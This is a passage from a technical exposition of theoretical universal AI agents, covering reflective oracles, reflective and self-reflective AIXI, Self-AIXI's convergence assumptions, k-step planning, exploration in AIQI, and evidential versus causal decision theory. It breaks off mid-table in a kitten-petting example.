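When two actions tie, the probability is exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random. Both actions are optimal, so neither answer leads to a mistake.

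$C$ only has estimates of the two values, but it can still output "left" with exactly the required probability by comparing a random number with those estimates as they improve. If the values are equal and the random number is 0.8, $C$ can output "right" as soon as it has computed the required probability to within 0.1, without ever determining that the values are equal.

The agent asks the oracle about $C$ but never runs $C$ itself. Running it would make the agent go right 35 percent of the time, even though left is better. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two in this way, then the winner with the third, and so on.

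A hypothesis about the agent can make the same oracle query. When left is worth 0.7 and right 0.4, the hypothesis gets the same "yes" as the agent and predicts left with certainty. If the oracle answers "yes" with probability 0.3 in a tie, the agent goes left with probability 0.3, and the hypothesis assigns left the same probability. The answer the agent will get can't be predicted, but the hypothesis's probability is correct. No hypothesis in AIXI's own class assigns the correct probabilities to AIXI's actions in every situation.

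### A mixture that belongs to the class it covers

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to plan with a mixture, so a machine with the oracle must be able to estimate the mixture too. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, gave the first construction. They thought it a fundamental flaw that AIXI's hypotheses cannot describe a world containing another system as powerful as AIXI. Their version of Solomonoff's method produces the next symbol of a sequence as follows:

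1. Draw a machine at random from the prior, using the oracle to complete it so that it always outputs something.
2. Calculate the probability that this machine would have produced the data so far, and keep the machine with that probability. Otherwise, start again.
3. Output the next symbol that the machine produces.

Suppose the prior is split evenly between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, and the data so far are two heads. The procedure keeps the fair coin with probability 0.25 and the biased coin with probability 0.81. It therefore ends up with the biased coin with probability $0.81/1.06$, or about 0.76, which matches Bayes' rule. The next output is heads with probability about 0.81.

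Each hypothesis here reads the data so far and outputs one symbol, so the oracle only has to answer questions about single symbols. The post *single bit reflective oracles are enough* describes an earlier design in which the oracle answered questions about whole strings, because environments produce endless output.

Putnam argued against universal predictors with a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely. A machine with the oracle can generate such a sequence against this predictor by asking the oracle about the predictor, so the sequence is among the predictor's hypotheses. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor prove that the predictor's probabilities converge to the correct ones in every environment that a machine with the oracle can generate. For this sequence, the correct probability is 1/2, because the oracle's answers make the sequence random.

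The procedure needs a prior it can draw from, with weights that add up to 1 and that a machine can estimate. Solomonoff's weights add up to less than 1, and a machine can only approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues handle such weights with a machine $Q$ that can read its own code. Let $\zeta$ be the completion of $Q$, which includes whatever probability the oracle adds when $Q$ fails to halt. $Q$ outputs the next symbol $x_t$ with probability

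$$\lambda_Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(x_{<t})}{\zeta(x_{<t})}\,\nu(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

This is Bayes' rule, except that $Q$ divides by $\zeta(x_{<t})$, which it can narrow down from both sides by querying the oracle about its own code. Solomonoff's predictions divide by the mixture's own probability for the data, which a machine can only approximate from below. With $Q$'s denominator, the estimate of the whole expression can only rise as it improves, and a machine can produce outputs with probabilities it can only approximate from below. $Q$ never runs a copy of itself, so there is no regress.

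For example, if two hypotheses have weights 0.5 and 0.3, then 0.2 of the total weight is missing. Suppose the first hypothesis assigns probability 0.8 to a 1 at every step, and the second assigns it 0.2. At the first step, $Q$ outputs a 1 with probability $0.5\times0.8+0.3\times0.2=0.46$, a 0 with probability 0.34, and nothing with probability 0.20. If the oracle assigns 0.04 of the missing 0.20 to the output 1, then $\zeta$ assigns probability 0.50 to a 1. After a 1, the hypotheses' weights become $0.40/0.50=0.80$ and $0.06/0.50=0.12$.

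The completed mixture still dominates every hypothesis. Completion never lowers a probability, so

$$\zeta(x_{1:t})\;\ge\;\zeta(x_{<t})\,\lambda_Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;=\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:t}),$$

where the factor $\zeta(x_{<t})$ cancels the denominator. The sum is at least $w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:t})$ for each hypothesis. Since $\zeta$ is the completion of a machine with the oracle, it also belongs to the class it dominates. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a simpler prior, in which a machine's weight falls by a factor of three with each bit of its code, would be enough to guarantee learning. The harder construction is worthwhile because it keeps Solomonoff's limit on the total prediction error, which depends on how simple the true hypothesis is.

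### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI uses AIXI's planning formula, but its hypotheses are environments that machines with a reflective oracle can generate. It calculates each action's value using the mixture over these environments, then queries the oracle to choose an action. Leike proves that this policy is computable with the oracle for every lower semicomputable prior. The agent's hypotheses therefore include environments that contain other reflective AIXIs.

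For this to work, both policies and environments need access to the oracle. To one agent, a second agent is part of the environment. If the second agent consults the oracle, so does the environment, and a hypothesis without access to the oracle could not describe it.

The oracle has to complete percepts as well as actions. No program can pick out the machines that always output a percept, so the agent cannot list only those machines and average them. With the oracle, it can list and average all machines, because the oracle turns even a machine that never halts into a proper environment. Wyeth and colleagues use a single typed oracle for this reason.

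The oracle removes the obstacle of computability, so the kind of hypothesis that reflective AIXI uses could predict reflective AIXI. The agent still doesn't predict itself, because its hypotheses take its actions as inputs, as AIXI's do. A robot running reflective AIXI would therefore still keep returning to the radioactive room if its history recorded the buttons it actually pressed.

With the oracle, the formula can be changed to use a mixture over whole histories, actions included. When a reflective AIXI acts in one of the environments it considers, a machine with the oracle could have generated the whole history, so this mixture contains a grain of truth, which joint AIXI's mixture may lack. Wyeth concludes that the usual merging theorem applies, so the mixture's forecasts of the agent's actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities along the history the agent actually produces.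 The theorem doesn't guarantee correct forecasts about actions the agent never tries.

Reflective AIXI's policy is also easier to compute than AIXI's, even though its hypotheses have access to an oracle. If we choose a limit-computable oracle, an ordinary program can pick actions at random with probabilities that converge to reflective AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, mainly for this reason. The advantage is smaller if a near-optimal action is enough, since AIXI can then be limit-computable too.

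### Matching Pennies between two reflective AIXIs

In Matching Pennies, suppose that the first player, who wins 1 if the coins match, gives probability $p$ to the second showing heads and cares only about the current round. Heads is then worth $p$ and tails is worth $1-p$. The machine $C$ outputs "heads" with probability

$$\frac{p-(1-p)+1}{2}=p,$$

so the first player's question to the oracle amounts to asking whether its opponent is more likely to show heads than tails.

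Suppose each player knows the other's code, and the first shows heads with probability 0.6. The second player can learn this from the oracle, so it values heads at 0.4 and tails at 0.6 and always shows tails. The first player should then always show tails too, which contradicts the 0.6. Any probability other than 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. When both probabilities are 1/2, both players face a tie, and the oracle's random answers determine which side each shows. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes this as a foundation for game theory in which players aren't special, since each agent treats the other as an ordinary part of its environment.

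Now suppose that the players know the rules but not each other's policies, and that they play forever. Each starts with the mixture $\zeta$ over all policies computable with the oracle. Each player's best response to its beliefs is one of those policies, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth about the other. A 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer then implies that their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If both players care very little about later rounds, each ends up showing heads about half the time. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2016 that reflective oracles could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and Wyeth and colleagues proved that they can.

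These agents learn to randomize, which is surprising because an agent of this kind randomizes only if two actions have exactly the same value. If the first player's $p$ were 0.5001, it would always show heads. Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact in 2001 to argue that such players could not learn to predict each other. They imagined adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to every payoff. Ties then have probability zero, so rational players never randomize. If each player could predict the other's choice, the loser would switch.

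Wyeth and colleagues reply that their result covers only payoffs that a machine can specify, which excludes almost all of these random amounts. They also explain that exact ties can arise because some machines in the mixture never halt, and the oracle determines how to complete them. If the machines that halt contribute 0.47 to the probability of heads and 0.49 to the probability of tails, the oracle can divide the remaining 0.04 so that both come to exactly 0.5.

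John Nachbar proved earlier that no class of policies can meet four particular conditions at once in games of this sort. One condition requires every randomizing policy to have a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the randomizing policy gives more than some minimum probability. The class of policies computable with a reflective oracle fails this condition. For example, one policy in the class queries the oracle at step $t$ about what the $t$-th machine on a list would do, and then does the opposite. This policy differs from every deterministic machine on the list at some step, so none of them can be its counterpart.

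If the players don't know the rules either, planning with a mixture no longer guarantees good play, because an agent may consider exploration too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues instead use *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If every player does this, each player's probability of being close to its best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know at the start that the others exist. The proof requires weights that add up to 1, so it doesn't cover Solomonoff's prior. Completing the weights one at a time with the oracle might not fix this.

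### Unlimited computation and shared oracles

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI defines rationality only by making the agent much bigger than the environment it has to learn about. Reflective AIXI removes the gap between the agent and its hypotheses by making the hypotheses more powerful, but an agent running on a physical computer is still far smaller than the world around it. Demski and Garrabrant say that agents based on reflective oracles can treat other agents like the rest of the environment but still have "several major limitations".

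Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor similarly concede that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Two real programs that try to predict each other will be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as what the other's code outputs. An agent with a reflective oracle can look up the probability of that output as precisely as it likes, so the theory does not explain how an agent should reason before it has finished a calculation. They say they aim to take a step toward a theory of very intelligent systems that reason about each other.

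The theory also offers little insight into agents that improve themselves. Wyeth thinks reflective oracles are a reasonable model of how agents reason about equally or less intelligent agents. A machine that designs a more capable successor has to reason about an agent more intelligent than itself. Reflective AIXI has no need for such a successor, because its policy is already optimal for its beliefs and it has unlimited computing power. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an agent could safely change its own decision procedure or goals while staying faithful to what its earlier version wanted.

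Agents that predict one another also have to use the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues call this "precomputed consistency", because a set of mutually consistent beliefs is computed before the agents meet. The players of Matching Pennies don't have to find the equilibrium by reasoning about each other, since the oracle's answers already contain it.

Wyeth and colleagues defend the assumption only in part. People have limited computing power, so when two people each try to guess what the other is thinking, they have to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of where they stop. Since some reflective oracles are limit-computable, Wyeth and colleagues consider it "at least distantly plausible" that human beliefs satisfy the grain of truth condition. Their argument doesn't explain why two people would stop at the same place.

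The assumption is much easier to defend for an agent predicting itself, because no other agent has to share its oracle. The rooms in the disaster site don't need to use an oracle, since the robot's hypotheses include every computable environment whichever oracle it has. Those hypotheses also include the robot's own policy, because the robot computes that policy with the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues expect the convergence results to hold in this case.

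### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle, which answers questions about a single mixture instead of individual machines. This mixture $\rho$, called the *reflective universal inductor*, is over machines that can consult the oracle and that produce whole histories, writing actions and percepts as bits on one output tape. For any history $h$, bit $b$ and threshold $p$, the oracle answers "yes" if $\rho(b\mid h)>p$ and "no" if $\rho(b\mid h)<p$. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

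This definition is circular too, since the oracle answers questions about an average over machines that use it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives each machine some weight. They don't know whether the prior determines $\rho$ uniquely. An agent that plans with $\rho$ can get its predictions from the oracle, so a machine with the oracle can generate a history that contains such an agent. That machine is one of the hypotheses in $\rho$, so the agent learns to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

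| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | any machine that uses the oracle | one mixture over such machines |
| Machines that never halt | the oracle fills in their predictions | they add nothing to the prediction |
| Prior | each agent can have its own | all agents share one |
| Questions per output | no limit | a limit fixed before the first question |
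| Planning | exact, over an endless future | approximate, over a limited number of steps |

The universal inductor's main advantage is its treatment of programs that never halt. For example, a five-bit program that loops forever has a weight of $2^{-5}$, or about 0.03. A reflective oracle can complete it into a forecast that pressing the left button leads to disaster, and that forecast has a weight of 0.03 in the agent's first decision, although nothing in the program supports it. In the universal inductor, the program contributes nothing. The difference matters less for learning. Meulemans and colleagues note that arbitrary completions don't prevent a mixture from converging to accurate predictions in a computable environment, and don't weaken the bound on its total error.

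The main drawback is the restriction on questions. Before each bit of output, a machine must calculate, without consulting the oracle, how many questions it may need, and then stay within that number. The existence proof depends on this restriction. A limited number of questions is enough to estimate the value of an action over a limited number of steps, but finding the exact value could take infinitely many. The agent therefore looks a limited number of steps ahead and accepts any action whose estimated value is close enough to the best. Over time, it can plan further ahead and allow a smaller error, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that do this still belong to the class of processes they consider.

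Several agents that use this oracle must share both the oracle and a prior, which is a stronger assumption than the one Wyeth and colleagues found hard to justify. A single agent that predicts itself has only one prior, so the limit on questions is the more serious restriction for it.

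## Agents that choose by predicting their own later actions

Predicting its own actions does not help an agent that still plans as AIXI does, with a maximum at every future step. The simplest way to use the predictions is to maximize only over the current action. For every later step, the agent averages over the actions it expects itself to take, just as it averages over percepts. This is *one-step planning*, although the agent still counts rewards far into the future.

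In the first two-button example, AIXI valued "left" at 1.75 with two steps to go. A one-step planner that gives itself a 0.9 chance of pressing the paying button at the second step values left at $0.75+0.9=1.65$ and right at $0.25+0.9=1.15$. It still presses left, because its uncertainty about its second action lowers both values by 0.1. Its choice can differ from AIXI's when one of the first actions leads to a situation in which it gives itself a lower chance of pressing the paying button.

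### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues designed Self-AIXI as a theoretical counterpart to programs such as MuZero, which learn to predict the results of their own search. It keeps AIXI's mixture $\xi$ over environments and adds a second mixture, $\zeta$, over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies that it might be following:

$$\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid h_{1:t})=\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})}.$$

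Percepts change only the agent's weights on environments, and its actions change only its weights on policies. Suppose the agent considers two policies equally likely, a careful one that presses the correct button with probability 0.9 and a careless one that does so with probability 0.5. It then expects to press correctly with probability 0.7. After five correct presses in a row, the careful policy has a weight of 0.95, and the agent expects its next press to be correct with probability 0.88.

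With geometric discounting by a factor $\gamma$, the value of an action is

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma\,V(hae)\big],\qquad V(h)=\sum_{a}\zeta(a\mid h)\,Q(h,a),$$

and Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest $Q$. AIXI's formula would have a maximum in place of the average that defines $V$.

When the agent predicts what it would do after action $a$, it should first update the weights on its policies as if it had taken $a$. Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the original paper omits this update, probably by mistake. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a careful policy and a careless one. The careful policy checks the map before a trip with probability 0.9 and then completes the trip with probability 0.9. For the careless policy, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5. Checking has no effect on this trip. Without the update, checking and not checking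 are both worth 0.7. With it, checking raises the weight of the careful policy to 0.75 and is worth 0.80, while not checking lowers that weight to 0.125 and is worth 0.55. The agent therefore checks the map, because doing so would be evidence that it is careful.

Self-AIXI improves by learning from its own choices. Its chosen action is always at least as good as the average that $\zeta$ expected. That action then becomes evidence for $\zeta$, so the agent comes to expect better choices of itself and values earlier actions accordingly. Catt and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, this process catches up with AIXI. As the history grows, the reward that $\xi$ predicts for Self-AIXI approaches the most that it predicts for any policy. To show that the two agents also do equally well in the true environment, they assume in addition that $\xi$ has learned what would happen if AIXI took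 over. The main argument has three steps:

1. Self-AIXI's own policy is in $\mathcal{P}$, so $\zeta$ learns to predict what Self-AIXI does.
2. Once it does, the best present action is worth hardly more than the agent already expected to get, so changing a single action would gain very little.
3. If changing a single action gains very little, following a different plan for many steps gains very little too.

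The first step assumes that the agent belongs to its own policy class, and Catt and colleagues did not give an example of a class for which this is true. The third step needs a condition on what the agent believes about actions it doesn't take.

Their experiments do not test either assumption. The self-predicting program, which did better than MC-AIXI in three of the five games, searched a tree before every action and used its self-predictions only in the rollouts, so it was not a one-step planner. Both programs also chose some actions at random, with a probability that started at 20 percent and fell to about 7 percent after 1,000 steps, whereas Self-AIXI as defined never explores this way.

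### Putting the agent in its own policy class

We can easily make an environment class contain its own mixture $\xi$ by adding $\xi$ to the class with some weight and scaling down the other weights. Averaging $\xi$ with itself gives $\xi$ again, so the agent's beliefs stay the same. The same method fails for Self-AIXI's policy, because adding the policy to $\mathcal{P}$ changes $\zeta$, which changes the values of actions. Self-AIXI may then choose differently, in which case the policy we added is no longer its own.

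Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a reflective oracle. They let $\mathcal{P}$ be the class of all policies that machines with the oracle can compute, and choose a $\zeta$ in this class that dominates the rest. A machine with the oracle can estimate both $\zeta$ and $\xi$, and so the value of each action, and then choose an action by querying the oracle, as reflective AIXI does. Self-AIXI's policy is therefore in $\mathcal{P}$, and $\zeta$ gives it positive weight.

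They prove this in two versions. In the first, an ordinary program must be able to estimate the probabilities in $\xi$ to any chosen precision. No program can list all the environments with this property, so $\xi$ can't be a mixture of them all. In the second, policies and environments share an oracle, and $\xi$ covers every environment that a machine with the oracle can generate. This closes the first gap in the convergence proof. Wyeth and colleagues leave the second gap open, noting that nobody had shown the condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

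### One distribution instead of two

Wyeth combines the ideas behind Self-AIXI and reflective AIXI in an agent called self-reflective AIXI. It is a one-step planner with a single distribution $\xi_O$ over whole histories, which is Solomonoff's mixture with a reflective oracle. It chooses

$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi_O}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t}a\Big].$$

As in joint AIXI, pressing a button can change what this agent believes about its environment before any reward arrives. In Self-AIXI it cannot.

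Wyeth observes that with a reflective oracle this difference matters less than it seems. Let $\xi^\zeta(h)$ be the probability of a history when $\zeta$ supplies the actions and $\xi$ the percepts. The two distributions $\xi_O$ and $\xi^\zeta$ are equal up to a constant factor, for the following reasons:

- A machine with the oracle can generate histories by drawing actions from $\zeta$ and percepts from $\xi$. It is one of the hypotheses in $\xi_O$, with some weight $c$, so $\xi_O(h)\ge c\,\xi^\zeta(h)$.
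- The action probabilities in $\xi_O$ form a policy that a machine with the oracle can compute, so $\zeta$ includes it with some weight $\omega$. The percept probabilities form an environment, which $\xi$ includes with some weight $w$. Multiplying the two gives $\xi^\zeta(h)\ge w\,\omega\,\xi_O(h)$.

If $c$ is 1/1,000 and $w$ and $\omega$ are both 1/100, then neither distribution gives any history more than 10,000 times the probability the other gives it. Each therefore dominates the other, and both learn the same processes. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that its actions and its environment are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that its own are not. Without an oracle, the second part of the argument fails, because the separate action and percept probabilities in Solomonoff's mixture are harder to compute than the hypotheses.

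A constant factor can still make a large difference early on. Meulemans and colleagues, whose agents also use a single mixture over whole histories, compare the bounds on total prediction error. Suppose the single mixture gives the true combination of policy and environment a weight of $2^{-20}$, while separate mixtures give the policy and the environment $2^{-15}$ each. The bound is then 20 bits for the single mixture and 30 bits for the separate ones. Meulemans and colleagues caution that these are only upper limits, so the actual errors may be closer together or even equal.

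### Corrupted actions, later and now

Self-reflective AIXI can learn to stay out of the radioactive room because it averages over the presses it expects to make there. This depends on Wyeth's assumption that a machine with the oracle can compute the environment, the agent's policy, and how actions go wrong.

In another example, self-reflective AIXI's predictions of its own actions change its choice. A robot can reach its goal by a ten-step ledge, which gives a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise, or by a safe detour, which gives 0.8. Radiation spoils each step on the ledge with probability 0.05. If the history records the steps the robot actually took, AIXI values the ledge at 1 and takes it. Self-reflective AIXI, once it has learned how often its steps go wrong, values the ledge at $0.95^9$, or about 0.63, and takes the detour.

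The true chance of success is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. The estimate has only nine factors because the agent predicts errors in its later actions but assumes that it controls the present one. This assumption can lead to a bad choice. Say the robot faces three buttons, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0. Whenever it tries to press A, it hits C half the time, but pressing B always works. Self-reflective AIXI compares the rewards that follow actual presses, so it tries to press A and gets 0.5 on average. Hardened AIXI, which reconstructs its intentions, would learn to choose B.

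Wyeth accepts this sort of limitation, arguing that a decision theory should identify the action we want if we have control. The assumption that the agent has control does no harm in two cases. If noise is equally likely to replace any action with any other, and not too likely to do so, the best action is still the best one to attempt. If the agent has no control at all, every choice is equally good.

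Noise can even help the agent learn. If every action always has some fixed chance of happening by accident, the history contains evidence about all of them. Without such accidents, the agent may never find out that it was wrong about itself. Wyeth argues that with them, the agent's estimates become accurate for every action and its choices become nearly optimal, but acknowledges in a footnote that this amounts to "smuggling in a free exploration rate".

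### Sink or swim

Wyeth illustrates the danger with an example suggested by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Staying is worth 0.5, swimming across is worth 1, and drowning is worth 0, so the best plan is to jump in and swim.

If a one-step planner believes that it would swim with probability $p$, jumping is worth

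$$p\times1+(1-p)\times0=p ,$$

so it jumps only if $p$ is more than 0.5. Suppose $p$ is 0.4. The agent stays, and staying tells it nothing about how it behaves in the water. If the policies that would swim and the policies that would sink predict staying equally well, their weights remain at 0.4 and 0.6 forever. Yet the agent is wrong about itself. If it fell in by accident, it would compare 1 with 0 and swim.

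AIXI takes the maximum of 1 and 0 and jumps. It might still refuse to enter the water if it thought the sea could be deadly, since no Bayesian agent is sure to explore when it fears a trap. The one-step planner is odd because it fears only its own later choice. Making it plan further ahead could remove this fear, but the same fear keeps the robot out of the radioactive room. Staying on the island would also be right if cold water really did make the agent's limbs misfire six times out of ten.

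The example also shows what the second assumption in the proof for Self-AIXI requires. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the amount by which the reward the agent predicts for itself after history $h$ falls short of the best possible. The condition is that from some time on,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\;\le\;(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma .$$

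The left side is the largest expected shortfall that any action can lead to, and the right side is based on the expected shortfall after the action the agent actually takes. With $\gamma=0.9$, the first shortfall can be at most about 1.11 times the second. If changing one action never gains more than $\beta$ on average, the expected total shortfall is then less than $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$, which is about 0.18 for $\beta=0.01$ and $1+\alpha=1.05$.

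On the island, the shortfall after jumping is $1-0.4=0.6$. If the problem ends when the agent stays, the shortfall after staying is 0. No multiple of 0 reaches 0.6, so the condition fails.

Catt and colleagues call a policy that meets this condition "sensible off-policy" and conjecture that Self-AIXI's policy meets it except in some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth, who calls the condition "reasonable off-policy", objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion". The condition requires the agent to know that it would swim even if it has never been in the water. The island is not an exotic environment, and a prior that slightly favors sinking is enough to produce the failure.

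### A broken theorem about self-trust

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with one easier to understand. If an agent knows its environment and its own policy exactly, and every action it takes is the best one given how it will continue, then its policy is optimal. Wyeth's theorem was meant to show that if an agent is almost certain of both, its policy is nearly optimal. The theorem assumes a deterministic environment and an agent whose distribution $\xi_O$ assigns weight at least $1-\delta$ to the hypothesis that combines the true environment with the agent's own policy. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, a small enough $\delta$ was supposed to bring the agent's expected reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

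This would have been a useful result, because the agent would not have to be certain that it controls its future actions. If radiation started to interfere with those actions, the remaining weight of $\delta$ would let the agent learn about the interference.

Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the agent will choose the best action at each later step, so it writes the value of each action as a series of maxima over later actions, as in AIXI's formula. But the agent chooses the action with the highest *estimated* value, and the estimate can be too low for an action outside its policy. The assumption about $1-\delta$ doesn't prevent this, because it only constrains histories that the agent's policy can produce.

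In the island example, suppose the agent's policy is to stay, and to swim if it ever finds itself in the water. It gives a weight of 0.99 to the hypothesis that it follows this policy in the true environment, and 0.01 to hypotheses in which it jumps and drowns. To estimate the value of jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped. The first hypothesis gave jumping a probability of 0, so its weight falls to 0, leaving only the hypotheses in which the agent drowns. Jumping therefore appears to be worth 0. The agent stays and gets 0.5, when it could have had 1 by jumping and swimming. It would make the same choice even if it had given the true hypothesis a weight of 0.999999.

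The agent fails because it treats the jump as evidence about which policy it follows. Under the formula that Wyeth and colleagues regard as a mistake, Self-AIXI would keep a weight of 0.99 on the policy that swims in the water, so it would value jumping at 0.99 and jump.

Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair the theorem but doubts that it is true as stated.

### Planning a few steps ahead

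Meulemans and colleagues define a compromise, the *k-step planner*, which takes a maximum over actions at each of the next $k$ steps, starting with the present one, and predicts its own actions after that. With $k=1$ this is a one-step planner.

On the island, a two-step planner takes the maximum over swimming and sinking, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. Outside the radioactive room, it takes the maximum over the two buttons and goes in, as AIXI does. Planning this way removes the swimmer's unfounded doubt, but it also makes the robot ignore a doubt that is justified. Longer crossings would need a larger $k$, and the agent would then overlook errors further ahead.

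Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under additional assumptions about the mixture, a $k$-step planner converges to optimal planning over an endless future, whatever $k$ is. Their intuitive explanation is that the agent learns to predict its own $k$-step planning. Planning $k$ steps ahead on top of that prediction has the effect of planning $2k$ steps ahead, which the agent then learns to predict in turn. But the agent learns to predict its choices only from situations it faces. If a one-step planner never enters the water, it can't observe itself choosing to swim, so the process cannot start.

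### Exploring instead of assuming

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the off-policy condition by making Self-AIXI sometimes choose at random. The modified agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability $1-\tau$ and a uniformly random action with probability $\tau$. Each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions therefore always has a probability of at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$.

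With $\tau=0.01$, the agent on the island jumps by accident about once in 200 visits. Once in the water, it swims with probability 0.995. If it can return to the island and try again, it soon learns that it will very likely swim after jumping, and from then on it jumps on purpose.

The general proof relies on the theorem about merging of opinions, which guarantees accurate predictions only along the agent's actual history. An agent that never explores can stay badly wrong about what would follow a jump, because it never jumps. Exploration gives every course of action some minimum probability. With two actions and $\tau=0.1$, the sequence "jump, then swim" always has a probability of at least $0.05^2=0.0025$. If the agent's overall error, meaning its largest error about the probability of any future event, has fallen to 0.00001, its average error in valuing what it does on that course is at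 most

$$\frac{2\times0.00001}{0.0025}=0.008 .$$

Each additional step multiplies this bound by 20. But discounting makes distant rewards unimportant, so the proof only has to cover a fixed number of steps, and the overall error eventually becomes small enough for all of them. An agent that values every action accurately along every sequence of that many steps can no longer gain much by following a different plan. This is the third step of the argument for Self-AIXI, but here it doesn't need the assumption about what the agent believes off-policy.

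Kim and Lee prove the lemmas specific to Self-AIXI and explain that the rest of the proof repeats, almost word for word, the one for their own agent. They conclude that Self-AIXI with constant exploration eventually comes within some $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward, where $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$. It can't get closer because its random actions keep reducing its reward. The result also requires that the agent's policy still belong to its policy class, which a reflective oracle can ensure.

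Kim and Lee developed the method for AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction". AIQI has no mixture over environments and none over policies. It predicts its own future reward directly:

1. After each action, it adds up the discounted rewards of the next $H$ steps and rounds the total down to a multiple of $1/M$. This total is the action's *return*.
2. It learns to predict returns from the history and the action, using a mixture over rules for predicting them. The return is only known after $H$ steps, so AIQI keeps several mixtures, each of which sees the returns at regular intervals.
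3. It takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in every environment in its class, and they give sufficient settings. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the agent can act at random once in 1,000 steps, round returns to thousandths and count the rewards of the next 66 steps. The theorem does not bound how long the agent needs. With these settings and two actions, the proof uses courses of action about 39 steps long, whose guaranteed minimum probability is below $10^{-100}$, so the guarantee applies only in the very long run.

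AIQI does not explicitly assign probabilities to its actions, but it still has to predict itself. An action's return depends on what AIQI does afterwards, so an accurate prediction of the return has to reflect AIQI's own policy. Unlike AIXI's mixture, AIQI's mixtures therefore need a grain of truth about the agent itself. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to provide this grain of truth.

Exploration helps only if the agent learns from its own behavior. Kim and Lee describe a game in which an agent must repeat one particular action for a whole episode to earn a reward of 1. If it begins with any other action, it gets a small safe reward, say 0.2. AIQI watches a player who, after starting the sequence, completes it only 10 percent of the time. It learns that starting the sequence is worth 0.1 and any other first action is worth 0.2, so it avoids the sequence, although it could complete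 it every time. AIXI would learn the rules from the same player and earn the full reward. Catt and colleagues have a theorem about Self-AIXI learning from another policy's history, but they assume that the agent already expects to do almost as well as a policy that succeeds.

The exploration must also continue forever at a constant rate. Kim and Lee note an earlier proof that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can meet their standard of optimality for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. But random actions are dangerous where mistakes are permanent. If drowning is permanent and $\tau$ is 0.01, the swimmer has a 0.5 percent chance of sinking on every crossing and only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 200 of them. The theorem still holds because it compares the agent with the best policy from the present moment on, and no policy can do better once the agent has drowned. Catt and colleagues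 had avoided such strong standards for Self-AIXI partly because agents that meet them "die with certainty". Kim and Lee leave more sophisticated ways of exploring to future work.

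## Treating one's own action as evidence

An agent that assigns probabilities to its own actions can also use those actions as evidence about everything else, as joint AIXI does when it compares the two buttons. Since Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, philosophers have argued about whether an agent should choose this way.

### Petting the kitten

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the disagreement using a hidden state $s$, which the agent cannot observe but which may influence both its action and its percepts. In one example, the hidden state is whether the agent has a parasite that makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. Someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to pet it.

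Evidential and causal decision theory predict the percept $e$ that follows action $a$ in different ways:

$$P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(e\mid s,a),\qquad P(e\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_s P(s)\,P(e\mid s,a).$$

The evidential agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about the hidden state and updates its belief accordingly. The causal agent treats the action as an intervention from outside, so its belief about the hidden state stays the same.

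Suppose a fifth of people have the parasite. Infected people pet kittens with probability 0.8, and everyone else does so with probability 0.2. Petting adds 1 to a person's utility, and being infected subtracts 10.

| | Infected if it pets | Infected if it doesn't | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential agent | 0.50 | 0.06 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
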